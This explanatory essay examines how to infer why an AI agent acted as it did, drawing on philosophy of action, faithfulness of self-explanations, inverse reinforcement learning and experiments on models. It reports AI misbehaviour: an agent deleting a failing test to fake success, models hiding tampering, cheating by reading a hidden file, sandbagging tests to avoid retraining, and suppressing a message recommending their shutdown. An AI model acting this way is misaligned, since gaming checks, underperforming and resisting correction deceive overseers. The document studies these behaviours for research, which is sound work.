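# Why an AI system acted as it did: inferring its reasons from its actions, and how far to trust its own account

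## What it means to ask why an AI system did something

Many AI systems now edit files, run programs and send messages on a person's behalf, as well as answer questions. When such a system does something unexpected, people can try to find out why by inferring the reason from what it did, changing the circumstances to see whether its behaviour changes, examining the computation inside it, or asking it. They are looking for the operative reason, the consideration that actually led the system to act. Much of the difficulty is that a good justification is easily mistaken for the operative reason.

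Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code, to make a program pass its tests. Each test runs part of the program and reports a failure if the result differs from what the programmer expects. One test is failing, and the programmer wants the bug behind it fixed. Instead, the agent deletes the test and reports that all tests pass, which is now true.

An AI agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete a failing test. It might do this because it wants a passing result by any means, because it mistakenly believes the test is obsolete and checks a feature the program no longer has, or because it misread the instruction as a request to remove whatever was failing. The deletion looks the same in all three cases, but the right repair differs. A clearer instruction would probably fix a misreading. An agent with a mistaken belief about the test needs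 better information about it. An agent that wants a passing result by any means may respond to a ban on deletion by rewriting the test so that it can never fail.

### What an investigator has to work with

The coding agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the reply piece by piece. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called the model's weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, using an automatic procedure that adjusts them until the model predicts a huge collection of text well. Further training on selected examples or with rewards for good results, called fine-tuning, can turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

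The weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular text on the way to the probabilities, so they change with the text. Whoever runs the model can record them, but working out what any pattern of them represents takes separate research.

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model combined with software that acts on that text. When the model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output to the model, which then continues. This definition requires less than the one used in philosophy. The survey *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) notes that a philosophical agent is an entity with desires, beliefs, intentions and the ability to act.

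The transcript is the record of the whole exchange: the instruction, what the model wrote, and every command and its output. It often includes a chain of thought, the text a model writes as reasoning before it answers or acts. For the deleted test, the chain of thought might read "this test covers the old refund rules, so I can remove it", followed by the delete command. The model produced this text word by word, like everything else it wrote. It is a natural place to look for the reason, but an investigator still has to establish that it had anything to do with the deletion.

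### Four answers to "why"

An engineer could tell the programmer that the activations at a certain point gave a high probability to a delete command, and that the software randomly selected it. This account of the mechanical cause is true whether the agent wanted the tests to pass by any means, thought the test obsolete or misread the instruction, so it does not help anyone choose between these possibilities, at least until somebody can say what the activations represent.

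Someone else could point to the training history. If fine-tuning rewarded the model whenever the tests passed, and nobody checked how it got them to pass, then training would have strengthened any habit that produced a pass, including deletion. That would explain where the disposition came from and make A more likely, but it would not settle the case, because the origin of a disposition can differ from the reason for a particular act. For example, a surgeon who went into medicine for the money can still operate on a patient because the patient needs the operation.

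A, B and C are competing descriptions of the agent's operative reason. A justification, by contrast, is a consideration that counts in favour of the deletion, whether or not it moved the agent. If the program really no longer has the feature, that fact helps to justify deleting the test even if it played no part in what the agent did.

Philosophers make similar distinctions for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts, and explanatory reasons, which explain the action. Its example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. She has been faithful, so her infidelity is not a fact that could favour any action. Her supposed infidelity still motivates him, and the fact that he believes in it explains what he does.

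If the agent deletes the test because it wrongly believes the test is obsolete, it is in Othello's position, with an operative reason but no justification. The reverse, where a justification exists but isn't the agent's reason, is harder to catch. Suppose the test is obsolete and a comment in the code marks it as obsolete, but the agent deletes it only to get a passing result. A reviewer who saw the comment would approve the deletion, and so would trust an agent that would have deleted a good test just as readily.

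### Having a reason and acting on it

The classic argument about that kind of case comes from "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), which the American philosopher Donald Davidson (2001) reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*. Whenever someone acts for a reason, he holds, they have a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind (a desire, a sense of duty, a passing whim) and a belief that this action is of that kind. He calls the pair the primary reason. All three explanations of the deleted test have this form. Under A, the agent favours whatever yields a pass and believes that deleting the test will. Under B, it favours a set of tests that matches the program and believes that this test does not match. Under C, it favours doing what the programmer asked and wrongly believes that deleting the test does that.

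A reason explains an action only under some descriptions of it. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. These are all descriptions of one action. His wish for light explains why he turned on the light, but it gave him no reason to alert the prowler. The coding agent likewise deleted a file, got the tests to pass and (let us suppose) removed the only check on refunds. If an investigator starts by asking why it sabotaged the refund check, they are using a description under which the agent may have had no reason to act.

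Davidson's central proposal is that the reason that explains an action is the one that caused it. Many of his contemporaries held that a reason explains an action by showing its point, by fitting it into a pattern of rules and purposes, and that causes play no part. Davidson replies that this leaves something out, because a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not have done it for that reason. In an example he borrows, a driver coming up to a turn raises his arm. The driver knows that he ought to signal and that raising an arm is how to do it, so he has a reason to raise his arm, but he could have been waving to a friend. On Davidson's account, the driver's reason for signaling explains why he raised his arm only if it caused him to raise it.

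Davidson also says that people can be wrong about their own reasons. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and can be wrong about which motive led them to do it, particularly when one is pleasant to admit and the other is not. So even people, who usually know their reasons without consulting any evidence, can sincerely give a wrong answer.

Davidson's case for the causal proposal rests largely on the lack of a better account of the "because". *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* challenges this argument. To explain why someone acted on one reason rather than another, it argues, the causal theorist must say that some reasons are motivationally stronger, and opponents of the causal theory can say that too. Causation may also not be enough to make something a person's reason for acting. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons,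 and Causes"*, discusses Davidson's later example of a climber who wants to be rid of the man on his rope and believes that letting go would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the loosening, but he did not let go intentionally or for that reason.

Something similar could happen with a language model. The word "obsolete" in a comment might raise the probability of a delete command just because the two often occur together in the text the model learned from. The comment would then have influenced the deletion even though the model never weighed whether the test was still needed. So showing that a piece of text affected what the model did is strong, but not quite conclusive, evidence about the reason it acted on.

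None of this affects the contrast that Davidson started from, which his critic also sets out to explain. The comment may be in the files and be a good reason for the action, and the agent may even have quoted it, but it can still fail to be the reason the agent acted.

### Three kinds of self-report

A self-report is anything a system says about its own reasons, reasoning or dispositions. Its timing strongly affects what it can be evidence of. A chain of thought comes before the action, so it could have influenced the action, but the order alone doesn't show that it did. An after-the-fact explanation is what the model writes when the programmer asks, "why did you delete the test?" That explanation cannot have caused the deletion. At best it correctly describes what did, and it may be a confabulation, a false account given without intent to deceive. A prediction is a report on what the system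 would do, such as "if a test kept failing, I would tell you and leave it in place." Predictions have the advantage that anyone can check them by setting up the situation.

It is a separate question whether any of these reports rests on introspection, meaning access to the system's own internal states, or on the same guesswork an observer would use. An agent's statements can at least be checked against more than a chatbot's can, because an agent also takes other actions. A coding agent, for example, can say that it never removes tests and then remove one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that in pure conversation a model's statements are its only actions, so when it asserts one thing and then the opposite, it is unclear which should count as its belief.

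*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) supplies the standard terms for two ways an account of a decision can be good. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. The paper is about explanations of language-processing systems in general, but the distinction applies directly to what a model says about itself. Suppose a model tells a programmer, "I removed the test because it covered the old refund rules." That explanation is plausible if the programmer finds it convincing, but it is faithful only if those rules are why the model removed the test.

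Jacovi and Goldberg warn that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's real reasoning. They also insist that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because someone who needs the explanation does not understand the model and can only report how convincing the explanation sounds.

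Showing that an explanation is useful also doesn't establish that it reflects how the model decided. In one thought experiment, an explanation system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

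They would also rather measure faithfulness by degree than as a yes or no. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so none would meet a strict standard. It is more useful to ask whether explanations are faithful enough for a given purpose, on a given kind of task or input. The deleted test shows why degrees are needed. If the agent deleted it partly to get a pass and partly because it took the test to be obsolete, a report that mentions only the second reason is accurate but leaves out what the programmer most needs to know.

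### Whether a model literally has reasons

Philosophers disagree about whether words we use for people, such as "wanted", "believed" and "misread", apply literally to a language model. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes a belief to be a representation of how things are and a desire to be a representation, or a ranking, of how things should be, and finds good reason to attribute both to many AI systems. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if that hypothesis explains its behaviour well enough, whatever its internal mechanism. This is close to what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that some behaviour of language models meets this standard. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about language agents under a wide range of theories, but allows that if the science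 of human cognition determines what a belief is, a machine that works very differently inside may not have any.

On the other side, *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* denies that language models can plausibly have the kinds of intentions that give words their meaning, but it grants that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from their outputs. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) only urges caution. It is harmless to say that a watch "doesn't realise" the clocks have changed, because nobody takes the remark seriously. People may well take such a remark seriously when it describes a system that behaves so much like a person, so the paper urges them to look first at how the system works.

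Part of this dispute can be tested by experiment. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether attributing a belief to a model helps predict what it will do. They used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. For each case, they gave the model 16 differently framed prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet.

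They then supposed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all the answers as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision the supposition has the form

logit Pr(yes | z) = a + b · logit(z)

where the logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), and a and b are constants for each question. The constants set how strong the belief has to be before "yes" becomes the likelier answer, and how sharply the model switches. If the model has no coherent belief, no single z will fit. For highly capable models one did. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of the answers and predicted the others, ranking them correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Weaker models did much worse.

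That is decent evidence that it can be useful to say a strong model "believed the test was obsolete". But it covers only beliefs about yes-or-no questions, and we learn much less from it about a model's goals, which A depends on. The experiment also raised the question of whose belief it is. Smolin and Wilder found that the inferred belief shifts as a model reasons, so one run of a model can differ from another. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, locates the thing we talk to in the thread of a particular conversation. If he is right, a programmer who opens a new conversation to ask about the deletion is asking a different entity from the one that made it.

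Chalmers also offers a way to discuss an AI system's reasons without settling whether it really has beliefs and desires. He uses the terms quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing it, whether or not it really does. Most claims about an AI system's reasons need no more than this. Suppose the agent deletes the test when a comment calls it obsolete and keeps the test when someone removes the comment. A sceptic can accept that result and take "operative reason" to mean whatever feature of the situation, or of the model's processing of it, the deletion depended on. The sceptic can also accept that a stated reason doesn't match that feature, or that a model predicted its own behaviour badly. But someone who seriously accuses the agent of lying about the test is saying that it believed one thing and told the programmer another,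 and is therefore taking the position that it really has beliefs.

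## Why actions alone do not settle the reason

The simplest way to find out why a coding agent deleted a test is to work backwards from the deletion. An investigator lists the reasons the agent might have had, then considers how likely each was to begin with and how likely it was to lead to a deletion. This often narrows the list, but it seldom leaves only one reason, and some doubt would remain even if the investigator had seen everything the agent ever did.

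### Working backwards from the deletion

The three explanations of the deleted test are that the agent wants to pass by any means (A), that it wrongly believes the test is obsolete (B), and that it misread the instruction (C).

The probability an investigator gives an explanation before seeing the deletion is its prior. The probability that the agent would delete the test if the explanation were true is the likelihood. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the probability of the explanation once the investigator has seen the deletion:

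P(reason | action) = P(action | reason) × P(reason) / P(action)

The bottom line, P(action), is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the listed reasons. Here is the calculation with invented numbers:

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wants a pass by any means | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| B: believes the test is obsolete | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
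| C: misread the instruction | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The likelihoods are below 1 because each reason could also have led the agent to act differently. An agent trying to get the test to pass by any means could have rewritten it. An agent that thought the test was obsolete might have asked before removing it. An agent that misread the instruction would more often have removed the faulty code than the test.

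The deletion makes a misreading much less likely and doubles the probability that the agent wants to pass the tests by any means. But a mistaken belief is still the most likely single reason, with the same probability as before, 0.5. A programmer who acts on that guess and gives the agent better information about its tests has an even chance of fixing the wrong problem. The calculation also divides all the probability among the listed reasons, so a reason that nobody thought of gets none.

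Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people infer each other's goals in much this way. In their model the likelihoods come from a theory of planning, which assumes that better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The value of an action is its expected cost with the sign reversed, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. If one action has a value one unit higher than another, the agent is about 7.4 times as likely to take it when β is 2, but only about 1.6 times as likely when β is 0.5.

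To test the model, researchers showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. They told people the dot was an intelligent alien, and paused the animation to ask where it was heading. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, people thought it less likely to be heading for a goal that lay straight through the gap. Across all the mazes, people's answers correlated at 0.97 with a version of the model in which the dot could switch goals, and at 0.82 with a version in which it had one fixed goal. These correlations measure how well the model matches people's conclusions, but not whether those conclusions are correct.

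The two versions also explain detours differently. If the goal is fixed, a detour has to be carelessness, so the model fits best with a low β. If the goal can change, the dot may have taken the same path by heading efficiently for one place and then for another.

### A goal and a way of pursuing it

In computer science, this problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns from a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward on average. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) starts instead from an optimal policy and looks for the rewards that would make it optimal.

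There are always too many answers. Suppose the reward is zero everywhere. Then every policy earns zero, so every policy is optimal, including the one the investigator observed. The lecture notes *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* write the condition for the observed policy to be optimal as

(I − P\*)⁻¹ g ≥ (I − P)⁻¹ g for every possible policy

Here g lists the reward in each state, P gives the probabilities of moving between states under some policy, and P\* gives them under the observed policy. Each side adds up the rewards expected under one of these policies. If g is zero, both sides are zero, so the condition holds trivially.

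Researchers get around this by adding a further requirement, such as choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies do equally well. But the method still assumes that the agent is good at achieving its goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They wrote about machines that learn what humans want, but the argument applies to any agent. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

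Now define an opposite planner, −p, which takes any reward function and does what p would do with the negative of it. Give it the negative of R:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

The two minus signs cancel. If p is perfectly competent, −p is perfectly perverse, meaning it always does whatever serves its goal worst. So a competent agent that wants the tests to pass and a perverse agent that wants them to fail will both delete the test. They will also act the same way in every other situation, so observing their actions can't show which agent is which.

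Preferring simple explanations gives little reason to reject the perverse agent. Armstrong and Mindermann tried this approach, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. In any reasonable programming language, adding two minus signs hardly lengthens the program, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the competent one.

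Some explanations are even simpler but useless. One describes an agent that has no goals and simply does what it does. Another describes an agent that gets a reward of 1 for whatever it actually does and 0 for anything else. A full explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour, and these two add almost nothing to that description. An explanation that people would accept also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal arguments, that this takes a lot of extra information. The problem of the two minus signs doesn't depend on that conjecture.

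### What else an investigator can bring

Nobody seriously thinks that the coding agent wants the tests to fail and is bad at making them fail. Armstrong and Mindermann also reject such explanations, but they argue that people rule them out using "normative assumptions", shared ideas about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that people did not get these assumptions from observation alone.

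An investigator who assumes that the agent is roughly competent can rule out the perverse agent, but will mistake an error the agent keeps making for a goal. For example, an agent that always confuses American and European date formats would seem to want the wrong dates.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to reduce that price by estimating goals and mistakes together. They had language models play games in which each of two players could, for example, pay into a shared fund. A model that pays in little may care little about the other player, or may fail to look ahead. They write the probability of each choice as

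P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × p_full + ω × p_one] + ε / n

Here p_full is the probability of the action if the model plans to the end of the game, and p_one is its probability if the model looks only one round ahead. The number ω is how often the model looks only one round ahead, and ε is how often it picks at random among the n available actions. Both p_full and p_one follow the exponential rule that Baker and colleagues used, with an extra term for a habit of repeating the last action. The researchers then look for the combinations of preferences and habits that best account for the choices.

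This improves on assuming perfect competence, but the argument about minus signs still applies. In the model, β cannot be negative. A negative β would describe the perverse agent, which favours its worst options. A reasonable assumption, rather than the data, excludes that agent.

Knowing how developers built and trained the system also helps, by changing the priors. If the investigator learns that fine-tuning rewarded the coding agent for passing tests and that nobody checked how it passed them, she might raise the prior for "wants a pass by any means" to 0.4 and lower the others to 0.4 and 0.2. With the same likelihoods, the posterior for that explanation rises from 0.40 to 0.63, and the posterior for a mistaken belief falls to 0.32. The best guess about this one deletion can therefore change because of training decisions the agent had no part in.

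Training records are also limited evidence of a system's reasons, because training that rewards results selects for behaviour. Two agents that behave identically for different reasons will earn identical rewards. To rule out one of them, an investigator would have to know something about the computation that produces the behaviour.

Observing the agent in more situations also helps, but it resolves only some doubts about the agent's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work from 2016 by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who separated two kinds of ambiguity that remain even when the agent is optimal. The first is harmless, because doubling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change what the agent should do. The second arises because many goals call for the same behaviour in one particular environment. An observer can remove it by watching the agent act optimally in a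 wide enough range of environments. Neither result helps with the perverse agent, because it behaves like the competent agent in every environment.

The three explanations of the deleted test are much easier to separate, because they predict different behaviour elsewhere. An agent that deletes a test because it believes the test is obsolete should leave alone a test it knows to be current, while an agent that wants a pass by any means might delete that one too. An investigator can wait for such a case to turn up, or create one by editing the transcript and running the agent again. Cases like this matter far more in practice than the perverse agent, because the explanations that cause trouble differ only in situations nobody has looked at yet.

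### Is there always a fact about the reason?

We have assumed so far that the agent had one reason or another and that the difficulty is finding out which. The philosopher Daniel Dennett disputes this in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) and in his 1991 essay "Real Patterns". On his view, we attribute beliefs and desires to a system as a way of predicting what it will do. The observer treats the system as rational, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position, and predicts that it will act rationally on them. If this works reliably across a wide range of behaviour, that is enough for the system to have those beliefs and desires.

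In "Real Patterns", Dennett argues that there are limits on which beliefs and desires we can reasonably attribute to a system, because they pick out real patterns in its behaviour. Someone who ignores those patterns can't predict the behaviour well without much more effort. But he accepts that two observers could attribute different beliefs to the same system and predict it equally well, and he thinks no deeper fact would then make one of them right.

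For Dennett, then, assuming rationality is part of what it means to attribute a goal, which gives him a quick answer to the perverse agent. Baker and colleagues note that he links beliefs and desires to actions through a principle of rationality, under which agents tend to choose the most efficient way to get what they want. Someone who explains behaviour by a perfectly perverse agent breaks this principle, and without it talk of goals is not useful.

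The strongest objection is that how a system produces its behaviour matters too. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and replies by looking up the next line. It would converse like an intelligent person, but Block argues that it would have no intelligence of its own. Nobody could build the machine, because it would have to store far too many conversations, but his argument only needs it to be possible in principle.

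The same objection applies to reasons. Suppose two coding agents delete the same tests in the same circumstances, but a representation of the tests as obsolete leads to the delete command in one agent, and a representation of the result as a pass leads to it in the other. Davidson asked which consideration caused the action, and the answer is different for the two agents. The objection therefore looks right about the operative reason for a particular act. A follower of Dennett could reply that the difference is of no interest if the agents would act alike in every possible situation, but investigators see only a sample of situations, and what happens inside the agents may be the best warning of where their behavior will diverge.

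Still, Dennett's standard is useful to investigators because a good account of what a system wants should predict what the system will do next.

### Preferences inferred from a language model's choices

Since 2025, several groups of researchers have applied roughly that standard to language models. They borrow the distinction in economics between stated preferences, which are what people say they prefer, and revealed preferences, which are what their choices imply. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the classical theory is about a single agent choosing what to buy on a given budget. In tests of language models, the prompt has to stand in for the budget and the model's text for the purchase.

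In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They then tried to find one set of scores, or utilities, that fit all of a model's choices, with higher-scoring outcomes more likely to be chosen. The scores fit larger models' choices better. Larger models also had fewer cycles, where a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

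Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the exercise with seven models and then asked whether the scores predict anything besides more choices of the same kind. The scores correctly predicted the model's choice in 94.4 per cent of pairs the researchers had held back. Next they gave the models writing tasks, such as essays, grant abstracts and translations, and attached a prize. If the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others. Other language models, which were not told about the prizes, compared the resulting pieces.

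The models did not work harder for the outcomes they had picked, though they might be expected to if they wanted those outcomes. The piece with the preferred prize won 51.2 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). When Zhou and Ackerman urged the models to do well, that version won 76.8 per cent of the time, which suggests that the models had room to improve and that the judges could tell good work from bad. Prizes that funded something harmful made the work worse, so the models were not ignoring the prizes altogether.

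That is fairly strong evidence against reading a neat ranking as a set of goals the model pursues everywhere. It covers only one way a preference might appear, and a model might still act on its ranking when choosing between actions, but that claim would need separate evidence.

Another worry is that a model faces no consequences when it chooses between imaginary outcomes. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the general principles models endorse with the decisions they make in concrete scenarios, such as whether to divert a trolley. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that these decisions are hypothetical too. In their own experiments, 20 models from ten providers had to choose a task and then start doing it.

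One experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task. The models usually leaned more towards the shorter version when the work was dull, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. That held when the amount of text was the same, so the models weren't only saving effort. In another experiment, each model chose which question to answer from each of 900 pairs. Nearly every model favoured questions designed to draw out what models write when left to themselves, which is mostly contemplative essays. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear.

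Wang and colleagues call these tendencies "leisure"-seeking and covert sycophancy. The choices are clear, but the names are explanations of them, which raises the same problem as the deleted test. A model may pick a contemplative question because it prefers that sort of work, or because the question resembles text it tends to produce anyway. Wang and colleagues admit that features correlated with their labels could be driving the choices. They also suggest that nobody deliberately trained many of these preferences into the models, though they could not test this without access to the models before fine-tuning. If they are right, an investigator who relies only on what developers meant to reward will start with some bad assumptions.

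Even a choice with real consequences has to be read together with a belief. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, show this with medical decisions. They asked models for the probability that a patient was ill and, separately, for a diagnosis. Leaving aside the option to defer, a model that minimises expected harm should diagnose illness when

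p × (cost of missing an illness) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

where p is the probability that the patient is ill. If the model puts p at 0.2 and still diagnoses illness, it is treating a missed illness as more than four times as bad as a false alarm. If it puts p at 0.6, the same diagnosis is compatible with treating a false alarm as slightly worse. An investigator who saw only the diagnosis could not tell a cautious model from a model that was simply more confident that the patient was ill.

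Yamin and colleagues could estimate the costs because they had also asked for the probabilities. Across four medical problems, the models' decisions were largely but not perfectly consistent with a single set of costs. The models were also poor at describing those costs.

How stable these preferences are depends on what changes. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) distinguish being coherent about economic content from being unaffected by things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. Some of the models that Wang and colleagues tested were so biased towards one position that they picked it at least 76 per cent of the time when the options were otherwise equal. Across all 20 models, more capable ones had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Without the strongly biased models, the correlation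 was −0.60. For choices between occupational tasks, the correlation without those models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

Wording and context also affect what a model chooses. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) described a purchase either as a pleasure or as something practical. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium option when the purchase was described as a pleasure. Calling it a special treat had a large effect, much larger than that of paying with a gift card. A preference measured under one description may therefore not hold under another. This doesn't make the models' preferences unreal, since people react to such cues too.

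Abels and colleagues tested whether language models' preferences stay stable across different kinds of task. They gave three models personas with different priorities, such as caring about the environment or about their own earnings. The models then played three games and took 15 preference tests, ten established and five designed for the study. The preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict what the models did in the games, but those estimated from one game had some predictive value for the others. So someone who wants to know how much a coding agent cares about passing tests would probably learn more from watching it on other coding jobs than from asking it to rank a list of outcomes.

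## Experiments that separate one reason from another

To find out why the coding agent deleted a failing test, an investigator can change something and run the agent again. She picks a change that should affect what the agent does if one explanation is true, but make little difference if another is.

### Choosing what to change

Suppose the programmer restores the test, adds a sentence to the instruction saying that the test is still needed, and runs the agent again. An agent that deleted the test just to get a pass may well delete it again, but one that deleted it because it thought the test was obsolete should now leave it alone. An agent that misread the instruction might or might not delete it again, because the new sentence doesn't correct the misreading but does make it harder to maintain.

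The agent deletes the test again. The posteriors from the first deletion now serve as the priors, and the likelihoods are again invented:

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of a second deletion | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wants a pass by any means | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.82 |
| B: believes the test is obsolete | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| C: misread the instruction | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.08 |
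| Total | 1.00 | | 0.245 | 1.00 |

The mistaken belief was the most likely explanation before this run, but now it is an unlikely one. If the agent had kept the test, the same calculation would have given probabilities of 0.26, 0.63 and 0.11, and the programmer would have had good reason to blame the belief.

She would have learned much less by running the agent again without the extra sentence. With the original likelihoods of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a second deletion raises the probability of A only to 0.60. An agent that wants a pass is twice as likely to delete the test as one that thinks it obsolete in the unchanged situation, but ten times as likely once the programmer has said that the test is needed.

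Changing the situation can also separate features that usually occur together, which more observation may not do. In a real project, tests that a comment marks as obsolete tend to be old and failing. If the agent often deletes such tests, an observer can't tell whether it is responding to the comment, the test's age or the failure. An investigator can find out whether the comment matters by adding or removing it and changing nothing else.

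### Ways of changing the situation

The basic method is to write two prompts that differ in one feature and run the model many times on each. Whatever the prompts share can't explain a difference in behaviour. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, used such a pair on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. While taking a maths test, R1 found a note from an earlier copy of itself. The note said that the copy had made the questions too easy so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. When asked afterwards whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 said no in 46.9 per cent of runs, compared with only 7.4 per cent when the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead. If R1 had been hiding the tampering mainly because it objected to weapons, the author of the note should have mattered less. R1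 expressed doubts about the note about equally often in both versions, which suggests that the difference wasn't simply due to R1 trusting its own note more.

A second method is to remove whatever the model stands to gain. In another of Singh and colleagues' experiments, a model had 15 tries to find a number between 1 and 1,024, with hints of "higher" or "lower" that were wrong 30 per cent of the time. The program that gave the hints also revealed which file held the number. Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese reasoning model, cheated by reading the file in 76.8 per cent of runs. It cheated less as the researchers made the hints more reliable. With perfect hints, when honest play was sure to succeed, it cheated in 8.1 per cent of runs. So most of the cheating depended on the game's difficulty, but a small part must have some other cause.

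Clarifying an instruction can test whether a model misread it. Singh and colleagues also gave models an arithmetic test along with a document saying that any model scoring above 50 per cent would be retrained to lose its skill and would not be deployed. R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5 per cent of runs, which looks like self-preservation, but its chain of thought showed much confusion about whether the user wanted it to do badly. The researchers reworded the material so that it no longer read like a request to fail, but kept the penalty for a high score. The rate of deliberate failure fell to 4.2 per cent. For OpenAI's o3 it fell from 31.6 per cent to zero, though Singh and colleagues are less sure why o3 had done badly, because they could not read its full chain of thought.

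Resampling means running the model again from a chosen point in a transcript, often after an edit. Everything that happened up to that point stays fixed. Singh and colleagues took a run in which R1 hid the tampering and chose a sentence stating that the earlier copy had already done the tampering. They restarted the run 50 times just before that sentence and 50 times just after it. R1 hid the tampering about 21 percentage points more often when the sentence was in place.

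### How many runs it takes

Software picks each of a model's words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a deletion in one run and not in the next. The number of runs an investigator needs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose she wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. If a change cuts the rate of some behaviour from 65 to 35 per cent, she needs a little over 40 runs of each version. If it cuts the rate from 65 to 54 per cent, she needs about 310 of each. If she never sees the behaviour, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives an upper limit on its rate. After 1,000 runs without the behaviour, the true rate is probably below 0.3 per cent.

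More runs don't help if the investigator chose the situation badly. Models seldom misbehave in the first version of a test, so researchers often adjust the scene until one does. Suppose a researcher does this with a scene in which someone threatens to switch the model off, then removes the threat. The misbehaviour will probably decline whatever its cause, because the researcher tuned the other details to produce it with the threat in place.

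Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) call this circular analysis in *Propensity Inference*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. They built 11 scenes in which a model could do something its users would not approve of, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the model. In each scene they varied 12 features independently, and they collected more than 600,000 runs from 23 models. To try to avoid circularity, they adjusted the scenes across random combinations of the features. Half of the features were "strategic", meaning they changed what the model stood to gain from misbehaving or how likely it was to get away with it. The other half included the date and how firmly the instructions discouraged misbehaviour.

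They measured effects in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A rise from 1 to 2 per cent and a rise from 33 to 50 per cent both roughly double the odds, though the second is far larger in percentage points. A conflict between the model's goals and those of the people in the scene multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by about 1.5. Overall, the strategic features explained about as much of the behaviour as the other features did.

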